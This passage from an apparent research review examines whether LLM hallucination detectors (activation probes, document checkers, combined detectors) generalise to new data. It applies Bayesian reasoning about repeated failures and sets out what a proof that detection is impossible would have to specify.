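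Earlier research suggests that models decline to answer by default, and that recognising a name switches this default off. A model would then hallucinate when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. A sparse autoencoder contained features for the language of refusal, such as apologies and polite phrases, but none that marked invention. If this holds more widely, a detector may have to look for a missing refusal instead of a sign of falsehood.

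### Detecting false names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector for false details in long answers. They wrote about ten times as many prompts as an existing collection, LongFact, covering specialist topics, biographies, court cases and requests for references. Language models answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4 then labelled the answers:

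1. It picked out each name, place, date, number and citation.
2. It searched the web for evidence about each one.
3. It labelled the item "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". A real name in the wrong place counted as unsupported.
4. The researchers discarded items whose wording did not match the answer exactly, and treated both of the last two labels as hallucinations.

A person who checked 50 items agreed with 84% of the labels. The team also inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia. The procedure caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. It correctly labelled every inserted error that it examined, and missed the rest only because it did not pick them out.

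If a fifth of the items in an answer were false, about 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be false alarms. Many of the mislabeled items would probably be true but obscure details. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to detect what is hard to verify online, one of the properties that Levinstein and Herrmann warned could be mistaken for truth.

The detector is a linear probe that reads the activations near the end of the network and gives each token a score between 0 and 1. An item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Training begins by fitting the score of every token and gradually shifts to fitting this maximum. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers. It is more accurate but can change what the model writes, unless training penalizes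 such changes.

The table shows AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. The training data included LongFact and TriviaQA questions, but nothing from the other two datasets.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| HealthBench (medical questions), unseen | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
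| MATH (competition problems), unseen | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

HealthBench is a fairly mild shift, because the training prompts included medical topics and the same procedure produced the labels. MATH is a much larger shift. Its solutions contain no names or dates to check, and the labels depend on whether the final answer is right, so a probe can't succeed there by learning what is hard to find online.

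Length could still help the probes on MATH. A solution's score is the highest score among its tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher, and harder problems probably need longer solutions. But perplexity used the same rule in this test and did 0.08 worse than the linear probe, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe did no better on MATH than semantic entropy (0.845 against 0.852), though the LoRA probe reached 0.885.

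Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the usual score on trivia, while those trained only on trivia remained about 0.10 behind on long answers, however many examples they had. Most researchers train on short answers, which are easier to label, and this may have caused some of the failures described in earlier sections.

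Obeso and colleagues do not consider the LoRA probe ready for use. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct items, it catches about 70% of false items in long answers. In a text with 100 items, 10 of them false, it would flag about 7 false items and 9 correct ones. When the team used it to stop Llama from giving doubtful answers to SimpleQA questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

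The target also leaves out many errors. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false even though the academy and the year are both real. The labelling procedure sometimes caught such errors by marking a whole phrase, but this makes the target's narrow definition less clear. The AUROCs also cover only items that the procedure had already picked out, while a detector in use has to find them itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026) adds a separate probe that finds entities by predicting whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same one, and a second probe then assesses each entity.

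### Reading another model's text

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a detector built on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's answers. Across five models, a detector's AUROC on other models' answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. This test and the CHORD experiments, in which ordinary probes failed, transfer different things between models, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

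An ordinary probe's weights fit only one model's coordinates, a problem CHORD has to overcome. Obeso and colleagues avoid it by running the text of another model's answer through the probe's own model, which produces the kind of activations the probe was trained on.

This method works even on commercial models whose activations aren't available, but it requires running a second model to read the text. The probe can't use the writing model's uncertainty and depends instead on what the reading model has learned. In these tests, probes on larger reading models did better, and every probe did worse on text by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text may include true facts that a smaller reading model hasn't learned. A probe on a small open model may therefore work poorly on text from the best commercial models.

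Training data from one model can also work for another. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own. But Simhi and colleagues, who studied errors that models make despite knowing the answer, found that probes trained on a model's own errors worked better than those trained on a generic set. Invented names may be similar across models, while errors made despite knowing the answer vary more.

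### Detectors that have evidence

A document checker estimates whether a source text supports a claim. Some checkers are small models trained on labelled pairs of claims and documents, and others are general language models prompted to give a verdict. For a long answer, the checker can judge each sentence separately or label each token.

There is good reason to expect this task to transfer, because supporting a claim means much the same in a news story as in a medical leaflet. One rule could therefore suit both, so λ in the domain adaptation bound should be small.

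LLM-AggreFact tests this on 11 human-labelled datasets, including RAGTruth. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports several checkers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported claims and their accuracy on unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | Average | Lowest dataset (ExpertQA) | Highest dataset (REVEAL) | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 60.2% | 90.0% | 85.9% |
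| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 59.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 60.9% | 89.1% | 86.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 76.5% | 59.6% | 89.6% | 82.2% |

Qwen and Claude are general models and MiniCheck and Granite Guardian are specialised, but their scores on each of these datasets are within a few points of each other. The differences between datasets therefore probably come more from the claims and labels than from the checkers. All four score above chance on all 11 datasets, although about 60% on ExpertQA is not far above it.

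Asking a more precise question may also help a detector. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector used without training examples from the benchmarks. Its median AUROC was 0.82 on six tests of whether a source supports a text. On RAGTruth, replacing a general question with one about faithfulness to the source raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. But the new question came from the prompt of the judge that had labelled the answers, so some of the gain may only be closer agreement with that judge. On most of the other tests, the more precise question made little difference.

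A narrower target can help internal-state detectors too. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents RAGLens, which uses sparse-autoencoder features to detect claims that a document doesn't support. Trained only on RAGTruth, it clearly beat the model's own reasoned judgement on two other datasets, AggreFact and TofuEval. Versions trained on AggreFact or TofuEval, which each cover a single task, transferred less well. The Samsung team had found no transfer with this kind of feature, so the feature type alone can't explain their result.

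*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) uses one checker with 2 billion parameters to compare answers with computer code and the output of software tools, as well as documents. The checker's F1 for marking errors was 0.69 overall and 0.60 on answers from coding agents, which were the hardest to check. Those answers often contain new code, and some of their errors are misunderstandings of what the user wanted, which comparing the answer with the evidence may not reveal.

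Without a source, a document checker has little to check answers against. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, MiniCheck's AUROC on questions about scientists was 0.81 when it had their profiles, and 0.99 when it could also compare the two candidate answers. On GSM8K, which supplies no such profiles, its AUROC was 0.56 without the comparison and 0.51 with it.

Search-based checkers, such as SAFE and FActScore, find their own evidence. They split an answer into separate claims, retrieve text about each one and judge whether it supports the claim. Obeso and colleagues note that this is slow and expensive, because one sentence can produce tens of claims that each need several searches. Belikova and Rykov point out that how a checker splits the answer also affects its score, because this determines how many claims there are to get right.

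Obeso and colleagues labelled their data with a search-based checker, so their tests of it give an idea of how accurate such checkers are. The checker had a hit rate of 80.6% and a false-alarm rate of 15.8%, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. They warn that text based on Wikipedia is probably easier to verify than real hallucinations. Search also fails when the web repeats a mistake or has nothing on the subject.

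Dubanowska and colleagues probably did not mean their negative result to cover checkers of either kind. In their introduction, they list methods that compare answers with a context, but say that the paper focuses on internal representations. Their guidelines are for research on model internals, and they recommend an external checker for marking errors. Only their broader remark that no known method generalises might include document checkers, and if it does, the results on LLM-AggreFact contradict it. If hallucinations are defined as unsupported claims and the source is available, claims (b) and (c) are both false.

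### When nobody knows which error will come

A critic could reply that this success comes from changing the question. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine doesn't know whether the answer will contain an invented citation, a real study with the wrong conclusion or a miscalculated dose. A detector for one of these errors would miss the others, and the person could wrongly trust an answer because it wasn't flagged.

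The usual answer is to combine several narrow detectors. The combination is itself a detector, so if it worked on ordinary new data, the answer to the original question would be yes. On GSM8K, Tong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.82 by combining detectors and 0.81 with the best single one, a small gain for the extra work. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) takes a related approach for models that process images as well as text. It trains a separate detector on each of several internal representations and combines their outputs.

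Combining detectors also raises the false alarm rate. Suppose four detectors each independently flag 5% of correct answers, and the system flags an answer if any of them does. It will flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of correct answers. Bringing this back to 5% would require setting each detector's threshold to flag only 1.3% of correct answers, and each would then catch fewer errors.

A system could avoid some of these false alarms by running only the relevant detectors, but it can't choose them by the cause of the error. Tong and colleagues worked out the cause of each error afterwards, with extra questions and repeated answers, and say that their labels are not meant for choosing a detector. A program can tell in advance, however, whether the prompt includes a document and whether the answer contains names, citations or code. It could then send answers to prompts with documents to a document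 checker, and look up any citations. That would still leave errors of reasoning and false relations between real things, for which the narrow detectors described here are weakest.

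## What repeated failure shows when there is no proof

Most detectors that researchers have tested did badly on unfamiliar data, but no theorem shows that they had to. The tests cover a few dozen detectors and a few dozen datasets. Claim (b), that detectors must fail under ordinary shifts, is about every detector that anyone could build. No number of failures would prove (b), because the next design might work, and a single detector that worked would refute it.

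The philosopher Karl Popper stressed this difference between claims that something exists and claims that it doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

A run of failures can end when a theory suggests a different place to look, as happened with element 72. Many chemists expected it to be a rare earth, and their searches failed. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that it should resemble zirconium instead, and in 1923 two researchers in Copenhagen found it in zirconium ores. It is now called hafnium.

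A working detector would be hard to recognise, though. The claim that a detector works under ordinary shifts is general, so good results on five new datasets don't prove that it will work on a sixth. In practice, test results can only make (b) more or less probable.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that in many ordinary cases absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the popular saying. If someone looks for bear tracks around a cabin and finds none, that is some evidence that no bear has visited, because tracks are more likely if a bear has been there. But if a friend staying in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, there would be none whether or not a bear had visited, so their absence would not be evidence.

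Some failed tests of detectors have the same problem. For example, the Samsung team's sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged nearly every answer in its cross-task tests, so its reported AUROC would have been about 0.5 whether or not its ranking of answers transferred.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The drug argument can be a good one if researchers have run trials that would probably have revealed side effects. Its strength depends partly on the trials' sensitivity, the probability that they detect a side effect when there is one.

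How much repeated failure shows also depends on how complete the search was. A railway timetable lists every stop, so if Hatfield isn't on it, the train doesn't stop there. An incomplete search is good evidence only if it has covered nearly all the possibilities. There is no list of all possible detector designs, so nobody knows what share of them has been tried.

### Five failures and fifty

Bayes' rule shows how much a series of failures should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability, before any attempts, that a detector can work under ordinary shifts. Let s be the chance that any one attempt would succeed if so. If the attempts are independent, then after n failures:

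P(possible) = p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

Suppose the probability that success is possible starts at 0.5, and that if it is possible, each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, if success is possible, and 1 if it isn't. After five failures, the probability that success is possible falls to 0.387 / (0.387 + 0.5), or 0.44. After fifty failures, it is 0.07.

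Nobody knows the true value of s, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Independent failures | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |

In Hahn and colleagues' terms, s is the sensitivity of one attempt. A drug trial with a sensitivity of 90% that found no side effect would lower the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.09. About 45 failed attempts to build a detector, each with a sensitivity of 5%, would lower the probability that such a detector is possible by the same amount.

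The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If five detectors are near-copies of one idea, so that they all succeed or all fail, their five failures count as one failure, and the probability falls only to 0.49.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) face a similar counting problem in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They study cases in which scientists trust a theory partly because nobody has found an alternative. They count theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, as one theory.

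By a similar standard, the five detectors in the Samsung experiments might represent only two ideas, since four were classifiers trained on a model's activations and the fifth was ReDeEP. Counted as two failures, they lower the probability to 0.47. Other teams' failures add less evidence than the same number of independent failures would, because most of them also came from training a classifier on one dataset at a time. Together, the failures are good evidence against that method but much weaker evidence about detectors that learn from many datasets or measure something else, just as failed searches among the rare earths were weak evidence about zirconium ores.

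### Impossible, or only difficult

Dawid and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, failing to find an alternative to a theory makes the theory more probable. The failure suggests that there are few alternatives, and the fewer there are, the more likely scientists are to have already found the right theory. But the failure also suggests that the problem is hard, and it might even support the view that the problem is "too complicated for our current science" more than it supports the theory.

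Failed detectors are open to the same two explanations. Suppose there is a 50% chance that success is impossible, a 25% chance that it is possible with s at 5%, and a 25% chance that it is possible but very hard, with s at 0.1%. Fifty independent failures change these figures as follows:

| | Before | After 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Possible, s = 5% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
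| Possible, s = 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The probability that success is possible falls only to 0.34, compared with 0.07 in the simpler calculation. The failures nearly rule out an easy solution but make a difficult one slightly more likely.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that Dawid and colleagues' proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. The objection has less force here because Dawid and colleagues were writing about theories that nobody can yet test, while a detector's failure is an ordinary experimental result.

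Another problem is that the same kind of argument can be made against (b). *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that failing to find a good argument for a claim can count against it, and adds that anyone who reasons this way should normally also consider the lack of arguments on the other side. There is no generally accepted detector, but there is no proof of (b) either. Suppose that if (b) were true, there would be a 30% chance that someone would have proved it by now. The missing proof then raises the probability that (b) is false, after fifty failures, from 0.07 to 0.10. The change is small because (b) could easily be true but unproven.

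Failures can be useful even when they are weak evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer discusses geologists who study the early Earth, from which so little survives that they can't expect to find much. He argues that they are still right to treat missing evidence as evidence of absence, because doing so gives them a framework for testing related hypotheses. Similarly, someone who supposes that probes can't transfer might look for the reason by testing whether truth has a different direction in each domain, or whether training on one dataset hides a direction that the domains share.

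*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* concludes from its negative results that practitioners should not assume one detector will work in every domain. This is good advice whether or not (b) is true. A hospital buying a detector needs to know whether it works on the hospital's own data, and the possibility of a better detector that nobody has built wouldn't help.

### What an impossibility proof would have to specify

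To prove (b), someone would first have to state it exactly. One version might be that every detector that reads only a model's activations and learns from one labelled source has an average AUROC of at most 0.55 on new sources of a certain kind. Changing any part of this claim could change whether it is true.

The first part is what the detector may read and learn from. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) reached opposite conclusions about the same game depending on whether the detector was given labelled falsehoods. A proof about detectors that read activations would also not cover detectors that can search the web.

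The proof would then have to define the permitted shifts. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) says that generalising to new data is unsolvable without assumptions about the task, since the new data could be completely unrelated to the old. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) cites a theorem that, in linear classification, every deterministic algorithm fails if every shift is allowed, even when the features that matter cleanly separate the two classes in all the training data. The problem becomes solvable with suitable limits on how those features can change.

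*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) offers a way to set such limits. Its "expansion function" describes how much more a feature can vary across all domains than across the training domains. The faster this function grows, the harder the problem. A proof of (b) would have to show that the function grows quickly for ordinary changes of data, such as from trivia to summaries.

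An assumption can also be weaker than it looks. Under covariate shift, an input never changes its label between the old and new sources. Ben-David and colleagues, in their paper on impossibility theorems, give an example in which this assumption holds but doesn't help a classifier on the new source. Points from the two sources alternate along a line, and all the old points have one label while all the new ones have the other. No input appears in both sources, so none changes its label. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the old source can be wrong about almost every new point.

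The required accuracy matters too. Ben-David and colleagues count a learner as successful if it will probably come within a small margin of the best classifier of its kind. A detector could fall short of this standard and still perform well above chance. For example, a proof that no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.95 would not rule out useful ones.

Finally, the proof must be about either the worst case or the typical case. Worst-case results are easier to obtain, but they support only claim (a), that every detector fails somewhere. A typical-case result must specify how common each shift is. One simple assumption is that every possible labelling of the new answers is equally likely. Every detector's average AUROC would then be exactly 0.5, because swapping all the labels turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, so high and low values cancel out. But this proves nothing about real data, where the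 labels depend on what is true.

Nobody has a precise description of the shifts that users ordinarily cause. Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that an expert in the subject could check, that mathematicians could state exactly, and that guaranteed success. In 2010 they thought very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements. A proof of (b) would need an equally realistic assumption that guarantees failure.

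### What would show that a detector works

A reported success can be wrong. Suppose again that p is 0.5 and s is 5%, and that flaws in the test make 5% of detectors that don't work appear to succeed. One reported success then raises the probability that success is possible from 0.5 to only 0.66. Now suppose a second team repeats the test, and that real successes always replicate but false ones replicate only 10% of the time. If the result replicates, the probability rises to 0.92.

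Independent replication is therefore valuable, but no one has yet independently replicated SpikeScore's results. Shared code makes replication easier. Li and colleagues have published the code for the OpenHalDet benchmark, so other teams can run selected detectors, datasets or language models without the large amount of computing power the whole benchmark needs. But a team that reused the original answers and labels would check only part of the result, because any mistakes in them would carry over.

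The designers should also finish the detector before anyone chooses the test data. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* points out that if the new domains are unseen, designers can use only the domains they already have to choose settings. Someone else should then pick the new domains, because the designers might choose ones that suit their method, perhaps without meaning to.

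*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) meets some of these conditions. It presents a detector that separates the part of an answer's internal representation that lines up with the question from the part that doesn't. The researchers trained it on three general question-answering datasets and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, without further training. Across four language models, it had the best AUROC on BioASQ of the detectors they compared, and its AUROC dropped the least relative to training on BioASQ itself. But the researchers chose BioASQ themselves, it was the only new domain they tested, and the results come from a single random seed.

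To count as a success, a detector also has to beat simple rules that don't assess truth, like the Samsung team's naive classifier. Suppose a test pooled equal numbers of answers to *HalluScan*'s science questions (93% hallucinations) and its commonsense questions (2.5%). A rule that flagged every science answer and no commonsense answer would have an AUROC of 0.95. Within the two domains, the detectors in *HalluScan* averaged only 0.60 and 0.66. A new detector with a pooled score of 0.90 would do worse than this rule, though its score might look excellent.

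### Polygraphs and machine-written text

Dubanowska and colleagues compare the search for a general hallucination detector to the long dispute over polygraphs, which record changes in a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. In 1923 an American court rejected evidence from an early lie detector because the method had not gained general acceptance among scientists. The polygraph still hasn't gained that acceptance, although no one has proved that lies can't be detected from changes in the body.

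Polygraphs failed despite scoring above chance in laboratory studies. A 2003 review by the US National Research Council found a median AUROC of about 0.86 in such studies, but warned that accuracy in real investigations was almost certainly lower. Fear can produce the same bodily changes as lying, and an honest suspect has more to fear than a volunteer in a laboratory. Hallucination detectors could end up in a similar position, with good scores on benchmarks but too little evidence from real use for anyone to rely on them.

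Researchers have proved both negative and positive results about detecting machine-written text. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues proved that a detector's AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV measures how much machine and human text differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Later that year, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that unless the two kinds of text are identical, a detector can get as close to perfect as one likes, given enough independent samples from the same source.

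Both theorems are correct. If the total variation distance between human and machine writing is 0.1 for a single message, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.595 on single messages, but the difference adds up over many messages. The impossibility result seemed conclusive only while people assumed that a detector had to judge one short text at a time.

Hallucination detectors can't use the same solution directly. All the messages from an automated account are machine-written, so each one is evidence about the rest. A model's answers to different questions can be a mix of true and false, so reading more of them does little to show whether any particular one is true. A detector can query the model again about the same answer, as SpikeScore does, but the new replies aren't independent samples, because the model may repeat its mistake every time.
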